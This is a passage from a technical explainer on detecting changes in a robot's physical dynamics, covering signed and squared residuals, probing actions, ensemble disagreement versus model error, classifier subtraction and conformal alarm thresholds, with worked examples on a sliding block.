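Squared residuals, negative log-likelihoods and tail probabilities don't use an alternative at all, and they also discard the sign of the residual. This turns out to be expensive for small shifts. The mean of $n$ signed residuals has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a shift of $\delta$ stands three standard errors from zero after

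$$n = \frac{9\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

steps, which is about 44 for the mass change. Squared residuals, measured in units of $\sigma^2$, average 1 in the nominal environment and have a variance of 2. The shift raises their average by $\delta^2/\sigma^2$, only 0.207 here, and this increase reaches three standard errors after

$$n = \frac{18\,\sigma^4}{\delta^4}$$

steps, or about 420. For smaller shifts the gap widens, because halving the shift multiplies the first number by four and the second by sixteen.

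| Change | Steps for mean signed residual | Steps for mean squared residual | AUROC of one squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more mass | 44 | 420 | 0.53 |
| 10% more friction | 234 | 12,100 | 0.51 |
| 10% less motor force | 36 | 288 | 0.54 |

With squared residuals, the friction change would take about ten minutes to show, compared with twelve seconds for signed ones.

The last column gives the AUROC when each transition is scored on its own. The values are barely above chance, even with a perfect model of the nominal physics. The mass would have to increase by about 84% for single transitions to reach an AUROC of 0.9. A low AUROC for a small disturbance therefore does not by itself mean the detector is bad, because noise may prevent any detector from doing better without combining steps.

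Signed residuals can cancel out, though, if the motor pushes the block back and forth. The heavier block lags in both directions, so the residuals average −0.023 m/s during forward pushes and +0.023 m/s during backward ones, and their overall mean is zero. Squared residuals are unaffected. Multiplying each signed residual by the direction of the push would prevent the cancellation, but the designer would have to know in advance that extra mass acts this way.

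### Changes that leave no trace

Some changes produce no evidence at all in certain situations, so waiting longer doesn't help. To show this, write the motor force as $F = k\,u$, where $u$ is the command and $k$ is the motor's gain, the force it produces per unit of command:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta t\left(\frac{k\,u_t}{m} - c\,g\right) + \varepsilon_t .$$

When the block coasts, $u$ is zero, and both the gain and the mass drop out of the equation. A block twice as heavy slows down at the same rate, because the friction force and the inertia both double. Even a complete motor failure would be undetectable. A change in friction is still detectable and provides the same 0.019 per step as when the block is pushed.

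If the block is at rest and the command is too weak to move it, its next velocity is zero whatever the sliding friction coefficient is. Sliding friction likewise has no effect on the robot while it stands still on wet vinyl.

Changes in mass and motor gain can also cancel each other, because only the ratio $k/m$ enters the equation. A 10% increase in mass has the same effect as a 9.1% loss of gain, for every velocity and every command. A detector can raise an alarm for either, but an operator couldn't determine from any amount of this data whether to remove a load or repair the motor. If both mass and gain increase by 10%, the next velocity doesn't change, so the detector can't detect the change. Separating them requires a force that doesn't come through the motor. For example, if the block also pressed against a spring of known stiffness, the spring's contribution to the acceleration would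 depend on the mass but not on the gain.

Other pairs of changes are indistinguishable until the agent changes what it does. At a push of 10 N, 10% more mass and 23% more friction both lower the next velocity by 0.023 m/s. At 20 N, the effect of the extra mass doubles, while the effect of the extra friction stays the same. Likewise, an uphill slope of about 1.1° slows a block moving forward as much as 10% more friction does. If the block reverses, the extra friction still slows it, but the slope speeds it up.

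So the evidence per step varies with what the agent is doing. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, handle this by summing the divergence over the steps after the change. They derive a lower bound on the delay from how fast that sum grows, and give a cumulative sum procedure over a limited window that attains the bound as false alarms become rare. If the motor pushes the block only on every second step, evidence of extra mass builds up half as fast, and the 67 steps become about 134.

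### How a controller can hide a change

A feedback controller corrects deviations from its target whatever their cause, so it can keep the states normal even after the environment changes. Suppose a controller adjusts the push to hold the block at 1 m/s. For the nominal block, the push must be 3.92 N to balance friction. If the mass increases by 10%, the block slows briefly, and the controller raises the push until the speed returns to 1 m/s, which takes 4.32 N. The speeds then look the same as before. Once the controller has settled, a detector that examines only states, or predicts the next state from the present one without the action, cannot detect the change.

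The change still shows in the residuals of a dynamics model that includes the action. Given a force of 4.32 N, the model predicts that the block will gain about 0.010 m/s per step, but the block's speed stays constant on average. This residual persists for as long as the controller keeps compensating.

But this residual is less than half of the 0.023 m/s that the same mass change caused under a 10 N push. Smooth driving at constant speed is good for the task, but it makes changes harder to detect. The evidence falls from 0.103 to 0.019 per step, and a likelihood ratio of 1,000 now takes 359 steps. A 10% loss of motor force needs about 291 steps instead of 55. 10% more friction would lead to the same 4.32 N and the same residual as 10% more mass, so the two are now indistinguishable.

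A score for unusual states and actions could detect the change through the extra 0.4 N, but only if the controller's pushes normally vary by much less than that.

### Probing actions

An agent can also choose actions for the information they provide. Pushing the block harder makes a change in mass easier to detect because the shift is proportional to the force. A push of 20 N yields 0.413 per step and reduces the steps needed from 67 to 17, while a push of 5 N yields 0.026 per step and takes 267 steps. Pushing harder doesn't help detect a change in friction, which only requires the block to keep sliding.

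Informative actions are less obvious in a complicated robot. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, trained a separate policy to find them. This probing policy acts for ten steps, and a network compresses what happened into a short vector. A prediction model then uses the vector to predict transitions from the main task, and the probing policy's reward depends on how much the vector reduces the prediction error. Afterwards, the policy for the main task receives the vector as an extra input.

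They tested this on two simulated robots. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, they varied the masses of four body parts, the damping of three joints and the friction of the ground. In Striker, where an arm hits an object towards a target, they varied the object's mass and damping. The test environments used parameter values that were absent from training.

| Information about the physics given to the task policy | Hopper: reward (higher is better) | Striker: final distance in metres (lower is better) |
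|---|---|---|
| None, but trained on varied physics | 1025 ± 49 | 0.297 ± 0.068 |
| Ten steps of random actions | 1101 ± 27 | 0.410 ± 0.047 |
| The ten latest steps of the task itself | 1143 ± 156 | 0.259 ± 0.038 |
| Ten learned probing steps | 1303 ± 173 | 0.162 ± 0.015 |
| The true parameters | 1474 ± 205 | 0.133 ± 0.034 |

The learned probes did better than both random actions and the task's own history, clearly in Striker and less clearly in Hopper, where the ranges overlap. In Striker, random actions did even worse than no information, possibly because a randomly moving arm seldom touches the object, and the object's mass doesn't affect what the robot observes unless the arm touches it.

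This is only indirect evidence for detection, since Zhou and colleagues measured success at the task and did not try to flag changes. The robot also returned to its starting position after probing. Without that reset, the Hopper reward fell to 1193 ± 304, and in Striker the method did about as well as the policy without any information. A robot that has to probe in the middle of a task may not be able to reset.

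They also estimated the physical parameters explicitly in Hopper. The mean squared error was about 0.00001 with two varying parameters and about 0.01 with eight. The error with eight may have been higher partly because some parameters mask each other, although eight numbers are also harder to estimate than two.

Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2018), in *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models*, infer the hidden physics from ordinary transitions instead of dedicated probes. Their ensemble dynamics model has extra inputs that represent unknown properties of the environment, and the agent updates its estimate of them after every step. They cite mass, friction and actuators as motivation but vary only the direction of gravity, which simulates walking up or down a hill. The inferred values followed the order of the slopes, and those for the steepest unfamiliar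 slopes fell outside the range for the training slopes. In principle, an operator could use such values to identify the kind of change. Such a model may also predict well again soon after a change, so a detector based on it would have to monitor the inferred values as well as the residuals.

Probing takes time and energy, and a sudden hard push may be dangerous. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, show how to ration an informative observation when a weaker one uses fewer resources. Their detector starts with the informative observation and uses it while the running total of evidence is zero or above. When the total falls below zero, the detector switches to the weaker observation until the total recovers or a set number of steps has passed. The detection delay stays within a constant of what the informative observation alone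 would achieve, even with a limit on how often the detector may use it before the change. In the block example, the motor would push gently by default and harder when the evidence began to suggest a change. The result assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known and that even the weaker observation carries some evidence, so it would not cover coasting as a way to monitor the mass.

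### What the calculation assumes

The numbers for the block are best cases, because they assume a perfect nominal model, independent noise and full observation of the state.

A model whose predicted velocity is 0.010 m/s too high produces the same residuals as 10% more friction. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) recommends designing the test for the least favourable pair of distributions when the designer knows only that the nominal mean lies within some range. If the predicted velocity could be off by 0.005 m/s in either direction, the remaining shift could be as small as 0.018 m/s for the mass change and 0.005 m/s for the friction change. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would then take 110 steps instead of 67 for mass, and about 1,490 instead of 359 for friction.

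Detecting a change from squared residuals also requires an accurate estimate of the noise level. Radio engineers have the same problem when they average the squared signal to find out whether a channel is in use. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) explains that if they know the noise variance only to within an interval, they can't reliably detect signals below a certain strength, however long they listen. For the block, the mass change raises the mean squared residual by 21%, but a 10% increase in the noise's standard deviation would have the same effect. An error of only 2% in the standard deviation is enough to mimic the friction change. Collecting more transitions in operation would not help distinguish these changes from an error in the noise level.

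Noise that persists from one step to the next also slows detection. Suppose the block slides over patches of rougher and smoother floor, and the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring steps, halving with each further step. The variance of the mean signed residual then triples, so detecting the mass change takes about 131 steps instead of 44. A detector that assumed independent noise would raise more false alarms than its designer intended.

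Sensor noise makes single transitions less informative. If each velocity reading has an error of 0.05 m/s, as large as the randomness in the motion, the errors in the current and next readings both add to the residual. This triples the residual's variance and reduces the evidence of extra mass in one transition from 0.103 to 0.034. If the robot has no velocity sensor, the model has to infer the velocity from a history of positions.

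In a deterministic simulator, $\sigma$ is zero, so the formula gives infinite evidence for every shift that affects the next state. The learned model's errors then limit detection.

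## Telling a changed environment from a poorly trained model

A change in the physics and an error in the model enter the residual in the same way, so a detector has only their sum to work with. Suppose that, from a given state and action, the nominal environment leads on average to the next value $f_0$, the changed environment leads to $f_1$, and the trained model predicts $\hat f$. The shift is $\delta = f_1 - f_0$. The model error is $b = f_0 - \hat f$, which is positive where the prediction is too low. With noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the residual is

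$$r = f_1 + \varepsilon - \hat f = \delta + b + \varepsilon .$$

Because the noise averages zero, the expected squared residual is

$$E[r^2] = \sigma^2 + (\delta + b)^2 = \sigma^2 + \delta^2 + 2\delta b + b^2 .$$

The cross term $2\delta b$ can have either sign. The table illustrates this for a robot's forward velocity when the noise is 0.05 m/s.

| Situation | Shift (m/s) | Model error (m/s) | Expected squared residual |
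|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, same physics | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Accurate model, changed physics | 0.15 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Poor model, same physics | 0 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Poor model, changed physics, same direction | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0925 |
| Poor model, changed physics, opposite direction | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.0025 |

The second and third rows are identical, which is why false alarms occur. In the last row, a real shift goes unnoticed because the model's errors happened to match the new physics. For instance, a model that has seen too few backward steps might predict too much slipping, and its predictions would become accurate when the floor gets wet.

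Repeating the same transition doesn't separate the shift $\delta$ from the model error $b$. A hundred observations from one state and action would determine $\delta + b$ to within about 0.005 m/s, but a sum of 0.15 could come from a shift of 0.15 and no model error, no shift and a model error of 0.15, or a shift of −0.05 and a model error of 0.20. Separating them requires an assumption about one of the two.

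Where coverage is high, held-out nominal runs justify assuming a bound on the model's error. If the model is never off by more than 0.04 in runs near a given state, a mean residual of 0.15 there implies a shift of at least 0.11. Far from the training data, there are no nominal runs to check against. The designer could instead assume that the dynamics vary smoothly, which limits the error a short distance outside the data, or that any change affects the whole environment. For example, a floor that is wet everywhere should also raise the residuals along the robot's usual gait, so if those stay normal and only backward steps have high residuals, a poor model is the more likely explanation. This reasoning fails if the only wet patch is in a corner the robot has never visited.

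The pattern of errors across state variables can also hint at the kind of change. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) reports that global changes often cause small errors in many state variables, while local ones cause larger errors in a few.

A Gaussian process models an unknown function's values at different inputs as jointly Gaussian, which gives an explicit formula for the model's uncertainty. *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and Barreau, 2026) splits each residual more finely, into noise, the difference in dynamics, the error of the Gaussian process, and a further error that arises because the model receives a noisy reading of the state as input. Only the difference in dynamics is a sign of a changed environment.

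### Reading the residual together with disagreement

Ensemble disagreement gives a rough estimate of how large the model error might be. It can't identify the cause of a residual, but it affects how strong the residual is as evidence that the environment has changed.

| | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Low residual** | The environment probably responds as before at this state and action. | The state is unfamiliar but the prediction was about right. This is weak evidence against a shift. |
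| **High residual** | The environment or a sensor has probably changed, provided that the ensemble is accurate here. | The model may be wrong, the physics may have changed, or both. This step alone cannot decide. |

A low residual with low disagreement is evidence only about the robot's current situation. As in the coasting block example, a motor can fail completely without affecting the next state, and a small shift in the dynamics can be indistinguishable from noise.

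High residual with low disagreement is the most useful combination, but a single step isn't conclusive, because noise alone occasionally produces a large residual and the networks may all share the same error. If the combination recurs over several familiar states, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A low residual doesn't show that the environment is unchanged when the networks disagree strongly. If their predictions range from 0.8 to 1.3 m/s, an observation near their average of 1.05 m/s is compatible with a large range of true dynamics, and a change in the environment and the model's error may have cancelled out.

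Combining the two numbers into one score loses these distinctions. In *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026), the monitor uses a single score to raise alarms but stores the residual, the ensemble spread and several other measurements separately, so an operator can check afterwards which kind of alarm it was. According to the paper, even the full log does not identify the physical cause.

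### Why the two causes often occur together

High disagreement does not rule out a changed environment as a cause of a high residual, because a real shift often leads the robot into unfamiliar states. When the floor first becomes wet, the robot is still in its usual posture, and the model accurately predicts what the next step would be on a dry floor. The foot slides, so the residual is high while disagreement is low. A few steps later, the robot is leaning in a way that rarely appears in the nominal runs. Disagreement rises, and the residual now includes both the effect of the slippery floor and the model's poor prediction for that posture.

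The first few transitions after a shift can therefore be the clearest evidence of it. But a high residual followed by an unfamiliar posture is only a hint, because a shove from a bystander causes the same sequence. If the robot recovers from the shove, its residuals should return to normal when it resumes its usual gait, whereas on a wet floor they should not.

In one of their simulated disturbances, Mittag and colleagues multiply every change in state by a constant factor and feed the result back into the simulator. They note that this drives the agent into regions it did not encounter in training. In their main comparison, which used other disturbances, disagreement alone reached an average AUROC of 0.864, even though it does not use the observed next state. Most of those disturbances corrupted the sensor readings directly, so the result is stronger evidence that disturbed inputs look unfamiliar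 to the model than that changed physics does.

An unfamiliar state is some evidence that the environment has changed. If a robot spends 2% of its steps in unfamiliar states on a dry floor and 60% on a wet one, an unfamiliar state is 30 times as likely on the wet floor. But if only one floor in a thousand is wet, the probability of a wet floor after one such step is only about 3%. An unusual command or a shove can also lead to an unfamiliar state, and both would have to be less likely than a wet floor before it made sense to attribute the state to a wet floor.

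### Dividing by the total predicted spread

A simple remedy is to demand a larger residual where the model is less certain. The standardised residual becomes

$$z = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}} ,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the ensemble members' means. The denominator is the square root of the combined variance that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use for their ensembles. With noise of 0.05 m/s and a residual of 0.15 m/s, the score depends on disagreement as follows.

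| Disagreement $\tau$ (m/s) | Total spread (m/s) | Score for a residual of 0.15 | Residual needed for a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.050 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.206 | 0.7 | 0.62 |

Suppose disagreement is 0.20 and the model's errors are Gaussian with that standard deviation. A detector that divides only by the noise would raise an alarm on about 47% of nominal transitions in this region. Dividing by the total spread cuts this to 0.27%, but it also makes real changes there much harder to detect. A real shift of 0.15 triggers an alarm on about half of transitions where disagreement is 0.005, and on only 1.2% where it is 0.20.

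This loss of sensitivity is partly correct, since the data don't support a stronger conclusion. But it would be wrong to report the low score as a sign that the physics is unchanged, because the test has almost no power when the model is very uncertain. A score of 0.7 means that nothing unusual happened only if the model is accurate.

Collecting more transitions restores the lost power only slowly, because the model's errors at neighbouring states are similar. If they were identical throughout the region, the mean of $n$ residuals would have variance $\sigma^2/n + \tau^2$. With $\tau = 0.20$, a shift of 0.15 would never exceed 0.75 standard deviations, however long the robot stayed there. Ignoring the correlation can cause false alarms. A detector that treated 100 such errors as independent would calculate a standard deviation of only 0.021 for the mean residual, so a constant model error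 of 0.15 would be more than seven standard deviations from zero.

Penacho Riveiros and colleagues account for this by calculating the covariance of the Gaussian process's errors between every pair of steps in a trajectory. They standardise the whole sequence of residuals with the total covariance, sum the squares, and compare the sum with a chi-square distribution to get the probability that a nominal trajectory would produce a larger one. The user sets the threshold to the false-alarm rate they will accept. The calculation requires known noise levels and dynamics that vary as smoothly as the Gaussian process assumes. It also treats the model error as random with mean zero. The cross term $2\delta b$ therefore averages to zero over hypothetical retrainings, but any one trained model has a fixed error at each state, which can still hide a shift.

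A direct comparison by Or found no benefit from scaling the residual by the ensemble spread. The test used recordings of PushT, a task in which a circular pusher moves a T-shaped block. An ensemble of five networks predicted the pusher's next position from its current position and goal. In short windows from held-out recordings, Or edited either the positions or the goals, for example by displacing the pusher or reversing the order of several goals. The AUROC for detecting these edits was 0.982 for the plain residual, 0.972 for the residual divided by the ensemble spread plus a constant, and 0.828 for the spread alone.

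These results don't show that scaling is bad for robots in unfamiliar states. The nominal windows came from the same set of demonstrations as the training data, so they probably contained few of the unfamiliar states where scaling prevents false alarms. The edits also made the inputs unusual, as the 0.828 for spread alone suggests, so dividing by the spread removes part of the signal. In addition, Or reports a single run, no physical property changed, and a difference of 0.01 is small.

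*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a real crane that also scales prediction errors. The system divides each error by the standard deviation of one network's predicted distribution, rather than by a measure of disagreement between several networks, and averages the result over a window. This scaling should help with noisy camera readings, but a single network's variance is not a reliable sign that the network lacks data.

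As another safeguard, the crane system's designers record nominal reference runs on the real machine and measure how far later errors lie from the errors in those runs. If the model is always slightly wrong about how the payload swings, the reference errors already include that mistake. The safeguard works only for errors that appear in the reference runs. A related correction subtracts the normal score at each timestep of an episode.

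### Withholding judgement

A detector can also leave a transition unclassified when the model is too uncertain, instead of shrinking the score. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) does this for robot arms that learn contact tasks from human demonstrations. The robot first uses a probability density fitted to the demonstrations to check whether its gripper's position and orientation lie in a region they covered. If they do, it compares the measured velocity and contact force with the expected values. It reports an anomaly only if the mismatch persists for a set number of control cycles.

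If the robot is outside the known region for the same number of cycles, it continues under the supervision of a user, who can help or stop it, and records the new data to refine its model. This response suits an unfamiliar state, because more data would reduce the uncertainty. It would be less suitable for a failing motor, because the robot might damage something while collecting the data.

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) choose a more cautious response in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*. In their simulations, a self-driving car uses an ensemble to predict a pedestrian's path and plans around it. When the ensemble's members disagree too much, the car stops using the prediction and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. The car avoided all collisions in their tests, including those in which the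 pedestrian ran straight towards it. This fallback doesn't require finding out why the prediction is unreliable. However, it makes the car drive more conservatively, and the protection holds only if the assumed maximum speed is correct.

Withholding judgement also delays detection of real shifts. If the robot spends three of every four steps in unfamiliar postures after the floor becomes wet, the detector discards those transitions and accumulates evidence at a quarter of the usual rate. In the worst case, the robot leaves the familiar region at once and never returns, so the detector never reports a change. Long periods without a verdict should therefore trigger their own response.

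A more serious weakness is that disagreement can be low where the model is wrong. Networks with the same design and training data may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose that each network's error has standard deviation $e$ and that the errors of any two networks have correlation $\rho$. For an ensemble of $M$ networks, the typical disagreement and the typical error of the average prediction are

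$$\tau = e\sqrt{(1-\rho)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{M}\right)}, \qquad \text{error} = e\sqrt{\rho + \tfrac{1-\rho}{M}} .$$

The table gives both for five networks whose individual errors are typically 0.15 m/s.

| Correlation of errors | Disagreement (m/s) | Error of the average prediction (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.116 |
| 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.144 |
| 0.99 | 0.013 | 0.149 |

When the networks' errors are independent, their disagreement overstates the ensemble's error, so the detector is too cautious. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, disagreement understates the ensemble's error by a factor of more than three. Adding networks barely helps at that correlation, because even infinitely many would leave an error of 0.142.

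A detector that abstained only when disagreement exceeded 0.05 would treat these transitions as familiar. Even if it divided errors by the total spread, about 20% of nominal transitions in the region would score above 3, assuming Gaussian errors, compared with 0.27% if the uncertainty estimates were accurate. These false alarms would fall in the table cell that seems to offer the best evidence of a shift. Haider and colleagues suspected this kind of shared overconfidence when scores based on variance alone did poorly.

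Contreras and colleagues calibrate their disagreement threshold on held-out data because raw disagreement doesn't correspond to any stated probability. Calibration controls how often the detector withholds judgement in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't help when all five networks make the same mistake, because their predictions then don't disagree. A density over states and actions, like the one Willibald and Lee use for gripper positions, doesn't depend on the networks, but it becomes harder to estimate as the number of variables grows.

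### Comparing the old model with a newer one

A large residual shows only that the old model predicted badly. Finding another model that predicts well would be more informative. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021) use this idea in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*. Their agent keeps a library of ensembles, each trained on data from one context, meaning one set of dynamics and rewards. After every transition, it compares the likelihood of the outcome under each ensemble with its likelihood under the current one. If another ensemble does better for long enough, the agent switches to that ensemble and its policy.

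Comparing models works best when the robot returns to a known context. If it has walked on both dry and wet floors, the model for each floor makes a specific prediction, and at the same state each can be accurate for its own floor. A feature that is hard to predict on either floor affects both likelihoods, so part of the model error cancels when they are compared.

For a context it hasn't met before, the agent has no second model to use. Alegre and colleagues compare the current ensemble with a hypothetical one whose prediction lies a fixed number of standard deviations $c$ from whatever the agent observes. For one variable, the log-likelihood ratio is then

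$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z^2 - c^2\right),$$

where $z$ is the residual divided by the total spread. This is a standardised squared residual minus a constant, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as total-spread scaling. With $c = 2$, a residual of 0.15 contributes 2.5 towards a new context when disagreement is 0.005, and −1.7 when it is 0.20.

A second model trained early on recent data can beat the old one merely because it has data from a region the old one lacks. Suppose the physics is unchanged, but the robot has entered an unfamiliar posture where the old model's prediction is off by 0.15, with a disagreement of 0.20. A new model trained on many recent steps in that posture predicts the right mean with a standard deviation of 0.05. The log-likelihood ratio then favours the new model by about 1.2 per transition, and after six transitions the likelihood ratio exceeds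 1,000. About 0.9 of the 1.2 would remain even if the old model's mean had been exactly right, because the new model's predictive distribution is also narrower.

A fairer comparison would test whether a single model can fit the old and recent data together. If the floor has changed, the two sets contain different outcomes for similar states and actions, so a single model cannot fit both. If the robot has only moved into a new region, one flexible model can fit all the data, and there is no reason to infer a change. The comparison requires some overlap between the states and actions in the two sets. Without it, a single model will fit any outcome, and the result is correctly inconclusive.

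To guard against undertrained models, Alegre and colleagues start detection only after a warm-up period in each new context. They use ensemble disagreement to decide when that period ends. They acknowledge that the method needs each context to stay the same for a while, since no method can cope with contexts that change arbitrarily fast.

Alegre and colleagues tested the method on the simulated runner HalfCheetah, with joint faults, a headwind and changes in the target speed. The agent detected the joint faults within a few steps and later reused the models it had learned for them. It also reacted to the new target speeds, which don't alter the physics, because its models predict rewards as well as states. But it treated the wind as part of the default context. They explain that the wind had little effect on the transitions and that one policy could handle both conditions without much loss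 of reward.

That outcome is reasonable for an agent that only needs to perform well, but for an alarm it would be a missed change. The problem could also get worse over time, because the agent keeps training its current model on new transitions. The default model would learn from the windy transitions and come to predict them as normal. A detector meant to flag departures from the original environment should therefore keep a frozen copy of the nominal model.

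For the crane system, Beddow and colleagues instead trained their model on simulated cranes with many different physical parameters, such as motor strengths between 50% and 150% of normal. A second network uses recent states and actions to estimate a learned numerical representation of these parameters, and the detector compares this estimate with estimates from nominal runs. Because the training data cover changed physics as well as normal physics, a weak motor within the simulated range doesn't have to look like a model failure. In tests with camera images alone, the system identified the weak motor in 88% of cases within that range.

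The designers also feed the prediction model the nominal parameters during monitoring. If they used the current estimates instead, the predictions would adapt to the weak motor and the residual would shrink. A collision doesn't correspond to any of the simulated parameters, so the system can detect it only through prediction errors, which a poorly trained model can also cause.

### Subtracting two classifiers

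With some data from the new environment, one can explicitly remove the effect of visiting different states. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) do this in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* to train an agent in one environment, such as a simulator, for use in another. They train two classifiers to distinguish data from the old environment from data from the new one. One classifier receives the state, the action and the next state, and the other only the state and action.

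By Bayes' rule, the first classifier's log-odds in favour of the new environment are

$$L_{sas'} = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(s,a)} + \log\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})} .$$

The first term is the change in dynamics, the second is the change in how often the agent visits this state and action, and the third is the relative size of the data sets. The second classifier's log-odds, $L_{sa}$, contain only the last two. Subtracting gives

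$$L_{sas'} - L_{sa} = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)} .$$

Suppose the data sets are the same size and a leaning posture is 20 times as common in the new data. If the physics is the same, both classifiers should give log-odds of $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, so their difference is zero. If the observed next state is also five times as likely under the new dynamics, the first classifier gives $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ and the difference is $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. A detector with only the first classifier would report a large change in both cases.

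Eysenbach and colleagues use the difference to correct the reward so that the agent avoids transitions that are likely in training but unlikely in the real task. On a simulated arm with a broken joint, the agent did considerably worse without the second classifier. Their explanation is that the first classifier alone can recognise old data simply because the agent visited those states more often.

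Another of their experiments shows why the action has to be an input. In a small grid world, they swapped the effects of "up" and "down" in one state and collected data with random actions. Because the actions were random, each next state was equally common in both environments, so an earlier method whose classifier ignored the action never succeeded. The version that included the action succeeded in 80% of trials.

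These experiments measured task reward, not detection accuracy, and the method could be unreliable as an alarm. Averaging the difference over new transitions estimates $D$, the expected evidence per step. For the sliding block with 10% more mass, $D$ was only 0.103, so even a small systematic error in either classifier would hide it or create a false signal. Overfitting is a particular danger because data from the new environment are scarce. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore added noise to the classifiers' inputs, and found that performance was poor with little or no noise.

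The subtraction also depends on overlap between the old and new data. If a posture appears only in the new data, both classifiers can identify it as new almost perfectly from the state alone. One might output a probability of 0.9999 and the other 0.999, which correspond to log-odds of 9.2 and 6.9. The difference of 2.3 would look like a substantial change in dynamics, even though the old data contain no transitions from that posture for comparison.

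The method therefore cannot raise the first alarm after a single odd transition. It is better suited to checking an alarm once the robot has collected a few minutes of new data, preferably including some from its usual gait. As a control, an operator could run the same procedure on two sets of nominal runs. The average difference should be close to zero.

### False alarms in rarely visited regions

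Few studies, even from 2025 and 2026, measure how well these remedies work. Studies usually report one false-alarm rate for all nominal data. In the experiments by Mittag and colleagues, for example, nearly all detectors raised alarms on about 5% of nominal steps, as the calibration intended. That average could hide large differences between states. If 4% of steps were in rarely visited states and the detector raised an alarm on 80% of them, a rate of 1.9% everywhere else would still give 5% overall. Conformal calibration has the same limitation because its basic guarantee also applies to the average.

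A changed environment is hard to tell from a poorly trained model partly because nominal test runs contain few unfamiliar states. If 20 episodes have 1,000 steps each and 1% of the steps are in such states, there are 200 of these transitions, and many are consecutive and so not independent. Experimenters could group the nominal transitions by distance from the training data and report the false-alarm rate for each group. Grouping them by ensemble disagreement would be less informative, because the familiar group would then include regions where the ensemble is overconfident.

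A stronger test would vary familiarity and physics separately. An experimenter could record the robot's usual gait on a dry floor and a wet one, then push it into the same unusual postures on both. Alarms in the unusual postures on the dry floor would be false alarms due to poor coverage in the training data. Missed detections in those postures on the wet floor would show how much sensitivity the detector lost in avoiding those false alarms.

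## Alarm thresholds with guaranteed false-alarm rates

Conformal calibration limits a detector's false-alarm rate using only nominal runs. It sets the threshold from the ranks of scores on held-out nominal data, so it works with any score, whatever its distribution, even one from a poor dynamics model. However, it assumes that the held-out scores and new nominal scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Data from a moving robot easily violate this assumption.

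### Setting the threshold by rank

In split conformal calibration, the standard version, the designer keeps the calibration data apart from the training data. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of nominal cases, the designer takes five steps:

1. Train the dynamics model, then fix both the model and the formula for the score.
2. Score $n$ nominal cases that were not in the training data.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
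4. Take the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm whenever a new score is above the threshold.

With 199 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rank is $200 \times 0.95 = 190$. The threshold is the 190th smallest score, and nine calibration scores lie above it.

The method assumes that the calibration scores and the new nominal score are exchangeable, so every ordering of the 200 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the 190th smallest calibration score only if it is among the ten highest of the 200, which has a 10/200, or 5%, chance. Ties can only lower this chance.

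Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ matters for small calibration sets. With 20 cases, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th smallest score, and a new nominal score exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rank is 20, which lowers this probability to 1/21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and therefore treats its error level as approximate. A false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 19 cases and a limit of 1% at least 99, because with fewer cases the required rank is higher than $n$.

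The same ranks also give a graded measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) turns each new score into a p-value by counting the calibration scores at least as high, adding 1 and dividing by $n+1$. If three of 199 calibration scores are at least as high, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. Raising an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or less is the same rule as the threshold above.

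The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. The threshold from any one set may give a higher or lower false-alarm rate. According to Novello and colleagues, this rate follows a beta distribution, which for 199 cases has parameters 10 and 190. About 90% of calibration sets give a rate between 2.7% and 7.8%, and 46% give more than 5%. A cautious designer could use the 194th smallest score as the threshold instead, which keeps the rate at or below 5% for about 93% of sets.

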